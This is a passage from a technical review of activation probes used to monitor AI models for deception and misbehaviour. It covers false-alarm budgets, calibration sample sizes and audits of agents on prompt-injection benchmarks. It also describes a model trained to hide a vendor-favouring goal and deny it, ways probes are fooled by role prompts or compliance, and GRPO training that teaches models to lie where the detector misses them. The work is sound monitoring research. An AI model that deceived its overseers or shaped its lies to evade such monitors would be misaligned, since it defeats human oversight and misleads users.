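Gao found a milder version of this reversal in a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training the probe to focus on false-alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. When Gao trained a variant for the 5% setting, detection dropped from 72% to 57%. Because of that failure, and because Gao had already seen the test results, the experiment doesn't establish a better training method. It does show that the probe with the highest AUROC can perform worse at the setting where it is used.

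The forum post *PSA* advises researchers who build detectors of misaligned behaviour to report the detection rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Probe A's detection rate would be zero at all three.

### What one alarm costs

The *alarm unit* is the piece of work that a single alarm disrupts, and it depends on what the system does after an alarm. If the travel service halts a booking until a person has reviewed it, the alarm unit is the booking, because the person reviews it once whether the probe raised an alarm on one message or on twenty. If the service instead discarded the suspicious message and carried on, the unit might be the message. In a ConSert, a single false reading can lower the guarantee for the whole composed system, so the alarm unit is usually the task.

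Test sets often consist of separate answers, but the false-alarm rate per answer is a poor guide to the rate per task when a task contains a hundred answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms per output instead. Its monitor checks each step of a model's output, and a safe output counts as one false alarm if any step crosses the threshold. For an agent, even a whole output may be too small a unit because, as Gao points out, one task can include several outputs, for example when the agent tries again after a failure.

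### How false alarms add up

Let p be the probability that one reading on a good task raises an alarm. The reading then stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p. If the task has n readings and they are independent, all of them stay below it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm on the task is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Gao's example, each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate and a task has ten readings. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With twenty readings, it is 64.2%.

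In practice, readings from the same task are rarely independent, since they share a topic, a set of instructions and much of the same text. Without any assumption about how they are related, R can only be placed between two limits:

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

R is lowest, at p, if every reading raises its alarms on the same tasks, and highest, at np, if no task triggers more than one alarm. For Gao's ten readings, these limits are 5% and 50%.

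A composed system has more readings. Suppose a task involves four components, each with its own probe, and each probe takes 25 readings with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the readings are independent, one component alone raises a false alarm on 22% of good tasks, and the whole system does so on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To hold the whole task to 5%, the rate per reading can be only 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. Because the whole-task rate is at most np, 0.05% per reading is low enough even if the readings are not independent.

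If each reading has a 1% false-alarm rate, the rate for the whole task could be anything from 1% to 100%. Testing the probes on more single readings would give a better estimate of the per-reading rate but would not narrow this range, so the integrator has to measure false alarms over whole tasks.

For a single probe, each task's score is its highest reading, and the task triggers an alarm exactly when that score exceeds the threshold. The false-alarm rate for tasks is then the share of good tasks whose score exceeds the threshold, however the readings are related. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which applies probes to models that control robots, uses the maximum over a whole episode in this way.

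The result holds only for tasks like those measured. If a provider set the threshold using tasks with 25 readings, the false-alarm rate could be much higher on a task with 200. A certificate would have to state the largest number of readings it covers and whether retries count as part of the same task.

### How many good tasks a threshold needs

Choosing the threshold that 5% of a sample of good cases exceed does not reliably keep the true false-alarm rate within a 5% limit. The sample can by chance contain too few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 good cases, and only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

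The error can be larger on real data. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to spot phishing emails, and a threshold tuned for 1% false alarms produced 4%, mainly because the model gave only 11 different scores, which left few places to put the threshold. A small classifier with 1,176 different scores produced 0.8%. Probes also give fine-grained scores, but a provider that rounded them before passing them to the integrator could cause the same problem.

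In a safer method, the developers first choose a budget α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and δ, the acceptable risk that the true rate is higher than α. They then collect m independent good tasks that they did not use to train the probe, and set the threshold at the highest score among them. The probe raises an alarm only if a later task scores above this threshold.

This threshold can go wrong in only one way. Imagine the score that exactly a share α of all good tasks exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m tasks in the sample scored below that value. Each task does so with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The developers need this probability to be at most δ:

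(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, and therefore m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, and the smallest possible m is 59. A 1% budget requires 299 good tasks. For the 0.05% budget per reading in the example above, the developers would need almost 6,000 independent readings. Readings from the same task are not independent, so 60 tasks with 100 readings each would not be enough. If the developers set the threshold on whole tasks instead, they need only 59 independent tasks for the 5% budget.

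A threshold based on the minimum number of tasks is stricter than necessary. On average, the highest of 59 scores gives a true false-alarm rate of about 1.7%, a third of the 5% allowed, so the probe misses bad cases. With more good tasks, developers can use a lower threshold at the same confidence. Gao had 372 good tasks for one dataset and could set the 5% threshold at the twelfth-highest score.

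Schirmer and colleagues also test a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over all possible calibration samples. By their formula, 19 good cases are enough for a 5% budget and 99 for 1%. But a certificate covers one probe calibrated on one sample, and if that sample is unlucky, the integrator can get a probe that exceeds the budget.

### Sharing a budget between providers

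The 59 tasks would have to run through the complete system, which is often impossible when the components are first connected after a customer asks for a flight. The integrator could instead divide the 5% false-alarm limit equally, allowing each of the four providers' probes to raise false alarms on at most 1.25% of tasks. At most 5% of tasks would then have a false alarm, whether or not the probes tend to raise alarms on the same tasks. This follows the pattern of a ConSert, in which each manufacturer analyses only its own machine.

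Dividing the budget increases the amount of data needed. A budget of 1.25% at 95% confidence requires 239 good tasks from each provider. Even then, each of the four statements has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the risk that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To be 95% confident in all four, the integrator would need 98.75% confidence in each, which requires 349 good tasks per provider.

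### When a probe should abstain

If developers have fewer good tasks than the formula requires, they cannot certify even the highest score they have seen as a threshold. Under Gao's rule, the alarm policy then abstains, which in practice sets the threshold to infinity, so the probe never raises an alarm.

One of the four datasets had only 23 independent good cases for setting the threshold. If Gao had used the highest of the 23 scores anyway, the risk of an actual false-alarm rate above 5% could have been as high as 31%. The risk of a rate above 10% would have been up to 9%, not far from the 5% risk that Gao allowed. An integrator willing to accept 90% confidence could have used this threshold for a 10% budget. Without a fixed rule, however, developers could relax the confidence level whenever they ran short of data, and the number in the certificate would lose its meaning.

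An abstaining probe raises no false alarms, but Gao does not report this as a success. The distinction matters even more in a certificate, because software that treats "no alarm" as "true" would grant the guarantee every time the probe abstained. The runtime evidence should be false when the probe abstains, so that the system falls back to a guarantee that does not depend on the probe.

### The four audits

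Gao compared three monitors on each dataset: a text-only classifier, an activation probe, and a combination of the two. The text classifiers were fairly strong, and on three datasets they included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, which was larger than the model being monitored. Gao set the thresholds at 95% confidence and decided before the analysis that a useful monitor had to detect at least 80% of bad cases at both the 5% and 10% settings.

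The first dataset, Models Under Pressure, contains requests with high stakes for the user. LASR contains requests that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B may refuse, and the monitors had to predict whether it would before it wrote anything.

In AgentDojo, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B receives a tool result that contains a planted instruction. Just after the agent read the result, the monitors had to predict whether it would carry out the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, as if the system were allowed to retry. Many cases had both safe and unsafe attempts. Gao counted these as good cases when measuring false alarms on the safe attempts, and as bad cases when measuring detection of the unsafe ones.

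The last dataset, ST-WebAgentBench, has an agent use customer-management software in a browser, and the monitors had to predict whether it would fail.

| Dataset and monitor | Good cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting (actual false alarms) | Detected at 10% setting (actual false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 69 | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
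| Models Under Pressure, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR, text | 372 | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| LASR, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, text | 100 | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, combined | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0.0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench, text | 23 | 0.850 | abstained | abstained |
| ST-WebAgentBench, combined | 23 | 0.871 | abstained | abstained |

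Adding the activations clearly improved detection on the first two datasets. At the 5% setting, detection rose by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 on LASR. The gains were smaller at the 10% setting, where the one on Models Under Pressure could be due to chance. LASR's test set is also flawed because 207 of its 969 requests appear in the training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor still detected 71% at the 5% setting, compared with 62% for the text classifier. Detection fell short of the required 80% on both datasets.

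Another AgentDojo probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, the highest on that dataset. But at the 5% setting, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. Even with so few cases, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a probe with a true detection rate of 10% would miss all 38 less than 2% of the time. Part of the discrepancy arises because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over cases with up to ten attempts.

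The choice of unit also affected the main monitors. With one attempt per case, the text classifier detected 36% of bad cases at the 5% setting, up from 5% with ten attempts. The combined monitor detected 14%, up from 3%. There were only 14 bad cases in that comparison, so the exact figures are imprecise. Still, the difference suggests that a test result for one retry policy may not apply to a system that uses another.

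The second failure on AgentDojo was in the opposite direction, with too many false alarms. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% for the probe alone and 20.0% for the combined monitor. Gao had planned to require at least 40 bad cases and got 38, so Gao labels the AgentDojo test as having too little support. That shortfall doesn't explain the extra false alarms, because Gao measured those on 75 good cases.

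Gao concludes that none of the four audits supports a valid alarm policy, but does not claim that activation monitors fail in general.

### Three different causes of failure

Gao could not set a threshold on ST-WebAgentBench because there was too little calibration data. Although the test part of the dataset had 2,237 readings, the calibration part had only 23 independent good cases, and the formula requires 29 even for a 10% budget. Nobody knows how many failures the probe would have detected if there had been enough good cases to set a threshold.

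*Poor separation* means that too many bad cases score no higher than the highest-scoring good ones, as with probe A. More calibration data cannot fix this. Poor separation limited LASR at the 5% setting. When Gao dropped the confidence requirement and used a more lenient threshold, the probe alone still detected only 75% of refusals. At the 10% setting, the same change raised detection to 81%, though false alarms reached 11.4%. Some of the shortfall at that setting therefore came from the caution that limited data requires.

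*PrefixGuard* (2026) found an extreme case of poor separation in monitors that warn of an agent's failure during a task. With false alarms limited to 10%, 25 of 48 test runs raised no alerts. These monitors sort an agent's progress into a few risk states, and successful tasks had reached the highest state so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the limit. On another benchmark, the same method detected 84% of failures with 8.8% false alarms, so the weakness depended on the tasks.

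A guarantee on false alarms does not improve a detector's ability to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. In the phishing test by Bista and colleagues, a certified threshold for OpenAI's GPT-4o met its guarantee and cut false alarms from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the share of phishing emails it caught fell from 89% to 56%.

A mismatch between calibration and use caused the false alarms on AgentDojo at the 10% setting. Gao had 100 good cases for calibration, enough to certify the threshold. If the test cases had come from the same population, the probe would have had a 0.17% chance of raising as many false alarms as it did. The text classifier also reached a false-alarm rate of 20.0%, which suggests that the test cases differed from the calibration cases in some general way and that the problem was not specific to the activations.

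Bista and colleagues bound this kind of error using ε, the total variation distance between the good cases in calibration and those in use. This distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two populations. A threshold certified for a false-alarm rate of α can then produce a rate as high as α + ε, so one certified for 1% could produce 6% if ε is 5%. An integrator seldom knows ε in advance, especially for a combination of components that has never run before.

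A system can also stay within its false-alarm budget overall but exceed it for one group of users. On AgentDojo at the 5% setting, the text classifier raised false alarms on 2.7% of all good cases. There were only two false alarms, both in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. A company that used the agent only for Slack would have seen nearly three times the certified 5% rate, though two alarms are too few to establish the true rate.

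### How many alarms are true

Even a probe that stays within its false-alarm budget may produce mostly false alarms, because serious deception is probably rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's text monitor covered tens of millions of runs of the company's own coding agents in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and no conversation from real use triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor may have missed some cases, and the figures cover only one company's internal use. Still, they suggest that an integrator should expect far more honest tasks than deceptive ones.

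Suppose that one task in 10,000 is deceptive and that a probe has a false-alarm rate of 1% per task. Suppose also that it detects 73% of deceptive tasks, the rate Cooney and colleagues measured for an earlier deception probe on role-play responses after correcting an apparent error in how its developers had set the threshold. Among a million tasks, 100 are deceptive and the probe detects 73 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 honest tasks, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are true is

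73 / (73 + 9,999) ≈ 0.7%

An alarm still raises the probability that a task is deceptive from 0.01% to 0.7%. That may be enough to justify sending the task to a monitor that uses more compute, or making a ConSert fall back to a lower guarantee for 1% of tasks. If human reviewers checked every alarm, they would examine about 138 tasks for each deceptive one they found.

The result depends heavily on how common deception is. If one task in 100 were deceptive, 42% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. These figures assume that the 1% false-alarm rate applies to the whole task. If it applied to each of 100 independent readings, the probe would raise an alarm on about 63% of honest tasks. With one deceptive task in 10,000, at most one alarm in about 6,300 would then be correct.

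If one task in 10,000 is deceptive, the false-alarm rate per task would have to fall to about 0.007%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be true. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold meets that rate would take about 41,000 independent good tasks.

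## What happens to a probe when its model joins a new system

A threshold applies to one model in one setting, even if developers use many good tasks to set it. Putting the model into a new system changes the setting. Gao ties every claim about a monitor to eight choices, including what the monitor should detect, when it reads the model, and which tasks developers use to set its threshold. Anyone who changes one of these choices must either test the monitor again or assume that the old result still holds.

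Seven changes are common when a model joins a system. The integrator writes a new system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and often gives the model a role. The model receives output from new tools and messages from other agents, and its runs may be longer. Someone may fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) or compress it to reduce its running cost. The provider may also update it without notice.

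Researchers have tested probes directly under new roles, fine-tuning and compression, and have partly tested them with tools and in long runs. None of the studies below tests how unannounced updates or messages from other agents affect a probe.

### One model, two customer tiers

Hollinsworth and colleagues built the lying model in their comparison of two identical denials. Its hidden goal depends on one line of its system prompt, which gives the user's customer tier as either "enterprise" or "free". When an enterprise customer asks about GPUs, the processors that run AI models, the model recommends renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. It denies having this goal. With free users, it behaves like Qwen3.6-27B, the model the researchers built it from.

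A student model learned the goal by being trained to match a teacher's output, including its reasoning. For enterprise customers, the teacher's prompt spelled out the goal and told the teacher to deny having one, while the student saw only the line stating the customer's tier. On the free tier, the teacher's prompt contained no goal, so the student learned to stay close to the original model. All the changes went into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model.

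The training worked as planned. The model recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 GPU questions from enterprise customers and none of 159 from free users. When interrogated, it denied having the goal every time on both tiers.

The researchers trained a probe on the activations of this modified model. After each denial, they removed the written reasoning and applied the probe to the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" The honest cases were denials of goals the model did not have. On the enterprise tier, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. On the free tier, its AUROC was 0.745 and it flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than it would flag among honest answers.

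Hollinsworth and colleagues explain this by persona, the character that a model takes on in a given context. The enterprise persona knows it has the goal. Training kept the free-tier persona close to the original model, so one might say that it "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is not a lie, and the probe is right not to flag it. This explanation is tentative. An AUROC of 0.745 is still above chance, so the probe detected some difference, though possibly only because the honest denials were about other goals.

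A correct probe result can still be useless to an integrator, because it applies only to the role in which the model was questioned. Suppose the travel service tests a model under a general prompt, asks whether it favours any airline, and gets a denial that the probe rates as honest. If the model favours an airline only when its prompt mentions business customers, the test will miss that bias.

Asking a model about a hidden behaviour during real work may make the behaviour easier to detect. In another experiment, the researchers put an example of the behaviour into the conversation before asking about it. This raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93 for a model that deliberately failed maths questions in English, and also raised it for all seven other models tested. A tester before launch would have to guess which behaviour to elicit, but at run time the behaviour may already be in the conversation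 when the operator asks.

### Roles that contradict the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* instead counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the answer fits the persona the model is playing. This is because users see the same false information whatever the model's internal reason for giving it. A certificate has to specify which of the two definitions it uses, because a probe that follows the persona's beliefs could satisfy one and fail the other.

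The test used 1,486 questions and three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question truthfully as an assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers then applied eight earlier linear probes.

On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in a test where every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed an assistant prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers under the same character prompt, the AUROC of Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it tended to rate the false answers as more honest than the true ones.

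Three further tests looked for the cause by setting truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable one.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare the correct answer "(13)" with the wrong answer "[11]".

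The table gives AUROCs on Llama for six of the earlier probes and a new one that the researchers built.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
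| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, every earlier probe performed worse than chance except the one built from "Are you being deceptive?", which gave reversed results elsewhere. This weakness is serious in a composed system because an integrator's system prompt consists largely of instructions. If the travel service tells its model to say falsely that only two seats are left, a probe that has learned to recognise compliance may rate the false claim as honest.

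The researchers fixed this with a small change to the training data. They trained the new probe on simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. They included both the right and the wrong answer to each question and labelled them by factual correctness, so the probe could no longer judge truth by whether an answer was obedient or likely. In the persona tests, its AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models.

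The perfect scores on the last three tests are less impressive because the researchers designed the training data to remove the shortcuts being tested. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The experiments also used single questions, but a model may drift into a role gradually over a long conversation.

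### Telling knowledge from wording

A false "I do not know the answer" and an honest one can be the same sentence. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested whether detectors could separate them without learning from labelled lies. Their persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations in deceptive roles, v̄_dec, and in honest ones, v̄_hon:

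d = v̄_dec − v̄_hon

A new answer with average activation z gets the score z·d/‖d‖, which measures how far z points along d.

On Liars' Bench, a collection of lies written by four open models, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 on Llama, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also outperformed those probes on Mistral and Gemma, but it did worse on Qwen, scoring 0.453 to their 0.559. An integrator who replaces one company's model with another's therefore cannot assume that the same method will work.

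The persona direction also depended on wording. In the hardest dataset, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether an answer contained a denial detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916. When the researchers compared only answers with identical text, the three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on Llama, while random directions reached 0.733.

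To isolate knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues had the AI model Claude Opus write 60 questions whose answers the tested model knew and 60 whose answers nobody could know. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a knowledge direction. On answers with identical text, this direction beat the random ones on Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840, where random directions reached 0.755). It beat them only narrowly on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where the test had just 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so part of the signal may come from the topic.

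Thresholds transferred worse than rankings. One supervised probe ranked Llama's answers to the hazardous questions with an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Even with new thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

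### What larger and more varied training sets achieve

Hollinsworth and colleagues have the strongest evidence that better training data makes probes more portable. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, most of them fairly simple conversations. Probes trained on it detected secret side tasks in tool-using agents' work with an AUROC of up to 0.987. When they increased the training set from about 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts, the AUROC rose for all twelve combinations of probe and model, although ten of the gains were 0.01 or less.

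Some thresholds transferred as well. The researchers set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on conversations like those in training, then applied it to models that had changed an answer because of a hint. On all but the smallest models, their most flexible probe caught 53 to 97% of the lies with at most 7% false alarms. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, two of the four types of probe wrongly flagged 20 to 97% of honest answers. An integrator who moves to a smaller model will therefore probably need a new threshold, and perhaps a different method.

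The effect of variety in the training data is harder to assess than the effect of size. With the total fixed at 39,000 transcripts, using 28 kinds instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Al Zami and colleagues found a clearer benefit for supervised probes on Llama. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, and probes trained on five together averaged 0.850, though the pooled probes presumably also had more examples. More varied questions for the role-players did not help the persona direction, which averaged 0.881 with all 150 questions and 0.911 with the best single group.

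A probe can also learn a shortcut from a large dataset if the shortcut works on every example. The probe with the lowest compliance score in the table above (0.032) was trained on almost 130,000 replies, the largest training set in the stress test. The new probe passed after training on simple statements because the shortcut failed on some of them. The stress test did not include the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, so it is unknown whether their broader dataset has the same weakness.

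### Tools, other agents and longer runs

The side-task results are also the best evidence that a probe can keep working after tools are added. However, the researchers set each threshold on honest steps from the test itself, so the results show that the ranking transferred but not that an integrator could have used an existing threshold. An existing threshold might not have worked well, since Gao's AgentDojo thresholds produced about twice as many false alarms as intended in the test.

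Even the template that formats a model's conversations can affect a probe. Some templates delete earlier reasoning when a new question arrives, and others keep it. In the hint experiment, keeping the reasoning raised the AUROC on both model families where the researchers tried it, although the probe may partly have been detecting the hint in the text.

The closest work on messages from other agents is AcMAS, which Gao cites as using activations to detect attacks among several agents. Detecting an attack is a different task from checking whether a lie detector keeps its error rates when other agents write to the model. In the stress test, prompts that assigned a role, rewarded a wrong answer or gave an instruction misled probes. Another agent's message could do any of these things, but whether it would also mislead probes is unknown.

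Probes built for short prompts have also missed attacks in very long ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a general follow-up question caused false alarms in their longer agent tasks, so they asked specifically about "a hidden side task". An operator can ask such a specific question only if they know what kind of misconduct to expect.

### Fine-tuning, compression and silent updates

The most systematic study of changes to the model itself is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained linear probes on two small models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and applied them unchanged to modified versions of the same models. The probes were designed to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests and personal data, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, but none was designed to detect deception.

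Compression here means quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision. For fine-tuning, Duan used adapters for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal data. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
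| Compression, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter loaded separately | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a compressed model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Compression rarely harmed a probe, probably because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, and merging the adapter into the model rather than keeping it separate made no difference. The loss depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes that separated unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. The unsafe-prompt probes held up even after fine-tuning for safety, so training a behaviour does not always break the probe that monitors it.

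AUROC understates the loss of detection at a strict threshold. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

In most cases, the information had not disappeared. Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions and fits a map A that turns each new activation x′ into an approximation of the old one, x. The original probe, with weights w and constant b, then reads the converted activation:

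Ax′ ≈ x

score = w·(Ax′) + b

In a separate test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. The repair also restores only the ranking of the probe's scores, so the developer would still have to check the threshold. None of the adapters taught a model to deceive, and the repair might not work if fine-tuning gave the model something to hide.

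Evidence on lie detection in fine-tuned models is thinner. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their modified models, so their results do not show whether a probe from the original model would still work. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle was trained only on the original model, yet its AUROCs on the eight modified models ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. This is encouraging, but running an oracle takes far more compute than running a probe.

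Al Zami and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of Llama that has information about the user's gender but denies having it. A detector combining their persona and knowledge directions scored 0.802 when they built it on the original model and 0.841 when they rebuilt it on the fine-tuned one. Random directions reached 0.824, so only the rebuilt detector did better than chance could explain, by a margin of 0.017. On Mistral, even the rebuilt knowledge direction failed, with an AUROC of 0.440.

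A silent update could make any of these changes, or substitute a completely different model under the same name. The probe would still produce scores, and they might look normal even if they no longer meant what they did before. Duan notes that this kind of failure is invisible until somebody measures the probe's performance again.

### Events that should void a calibration

Duan recommends retesting by default after any fine-tuning and running at least a quick check after compression. The rules below extend this principle to the other changes. Where direct evidence is missing, as with other agents and silent updates, the rules favor testing.

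| Event | What has to happen before the probe counts as evidence again |
|---|---|
| New system prompt, role or customer tier | Test good tasks and known lies under that prompt |
| New tool, data source or partner agent | Measure false alarms over whole tasks with it connected |
| Longer runs, or more probe readings per task, than in the test | Set a new threshold on tasks of that length |
| New follow-up question or conversation template | Repeat the test with the exact text the model will process |
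| Fine-tuning, or a new or changed adapter | Repair or retrain the probe, then repeat the full test |
| Compression | Run a short check, and the full test if performance has dropped |
| New model version, or a version nobody can confirm | Treat the evidence as false until the full test is complete |
| False alarms in use clearly above the budget | Suspend the probe and look for a change in the tasks or the model |

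The new test has to include lies as well as good tasks. On the free tier, the Bird Labs probe rarely raised an alarm, so a test that measured only false alarms would have passed it. For a 5% limit on false alarms, an integrator needs at least 59 good tasks, and a model that works in three roles needs 59 for each role to have its own guarantee. By the same reasoning, the integrator needs at least 14 independent known lies. If the probe catches all of them, the integrator can be 95% confident that it detects more than 80% of lies of that kind, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. The lies must come from the role being tested, because catching 14 lies on the enterprise tier would not have shown whether the probe could catch lies on the free tier.

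## Training pressure and users who adapt

A retest measures how well a probe detects the lies a model tells now, but the model may start to tell different lies if the developer then uses the probe's scores in training. Rewarding low scores can make the model honest, because honest answers usually score low, but it can also make the model tell lies that the probe scores low. Either way, the probe raises fewer alarms, so an integrator who sees only the alarms can't tell which has happened.

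### Using a probe to train for honesty

Developers have a practical reason to take this risk. Language models learn partly from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. A hurried labeller may choose a plausible lie, but careful checking is expensive. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a procedure that uses a probe to decide which answers get the careful check. Flagged answers go to a labeller who recognises lies. The rest go to a cheaper labeller, who prefers a lie to the truth unless somebody points out the lie.

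The researchers simulated both labellers with a formula and built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, called DolusChat. Each conversation gives the model some facts and a question, and the dataset includes one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer says no. The researchers trained a linear probe as the detector on 5% of the examples and left those examples out of all later training.

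A lie that the probe missed earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer earned 1, and a lie that the probe caught earned −1. The chance that the labeller preferred the lie depended on the rewards for the lie, R_d, and for the truth, R_t:

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_d) / (exp(R_d) + exp(R_t))

This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. (The 2025 paper prints 5% for the second figure, but its own formula gives 12%.)

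If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns a reward of 1, so lying earns less on average once the probe catches more than a third of lies. This holds only if the model can't tell which lies the probe will miss. A model that can tell earns more by lying in just those cases, even if they are rare.

### What made the model honest or evasive

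Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gave deceptive answers 22% of the time before training. Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question. A second model, trained to predict the labellers' preferences, scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers without generating its own.

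The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the trained model's answers when the probe caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this difference to GRPO letting the model explore, which gives it direct feedback on which answers fool the system. Consistent with this, GRPO produced dishonest models at detection rates well above one third, where lying at random would have reduced the model's reward.

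The outcome also depended on how far the model could move from its starting point. GRPO maximises the reward R minus a penalty:

J = R − β·D_KL

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's answers differ from those of a reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that difference. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty (β below 0.05) led to an undetected-lie rate of about 90%, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. When the probe caught about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to the reference model's, so it helps only if the reference model is honest.

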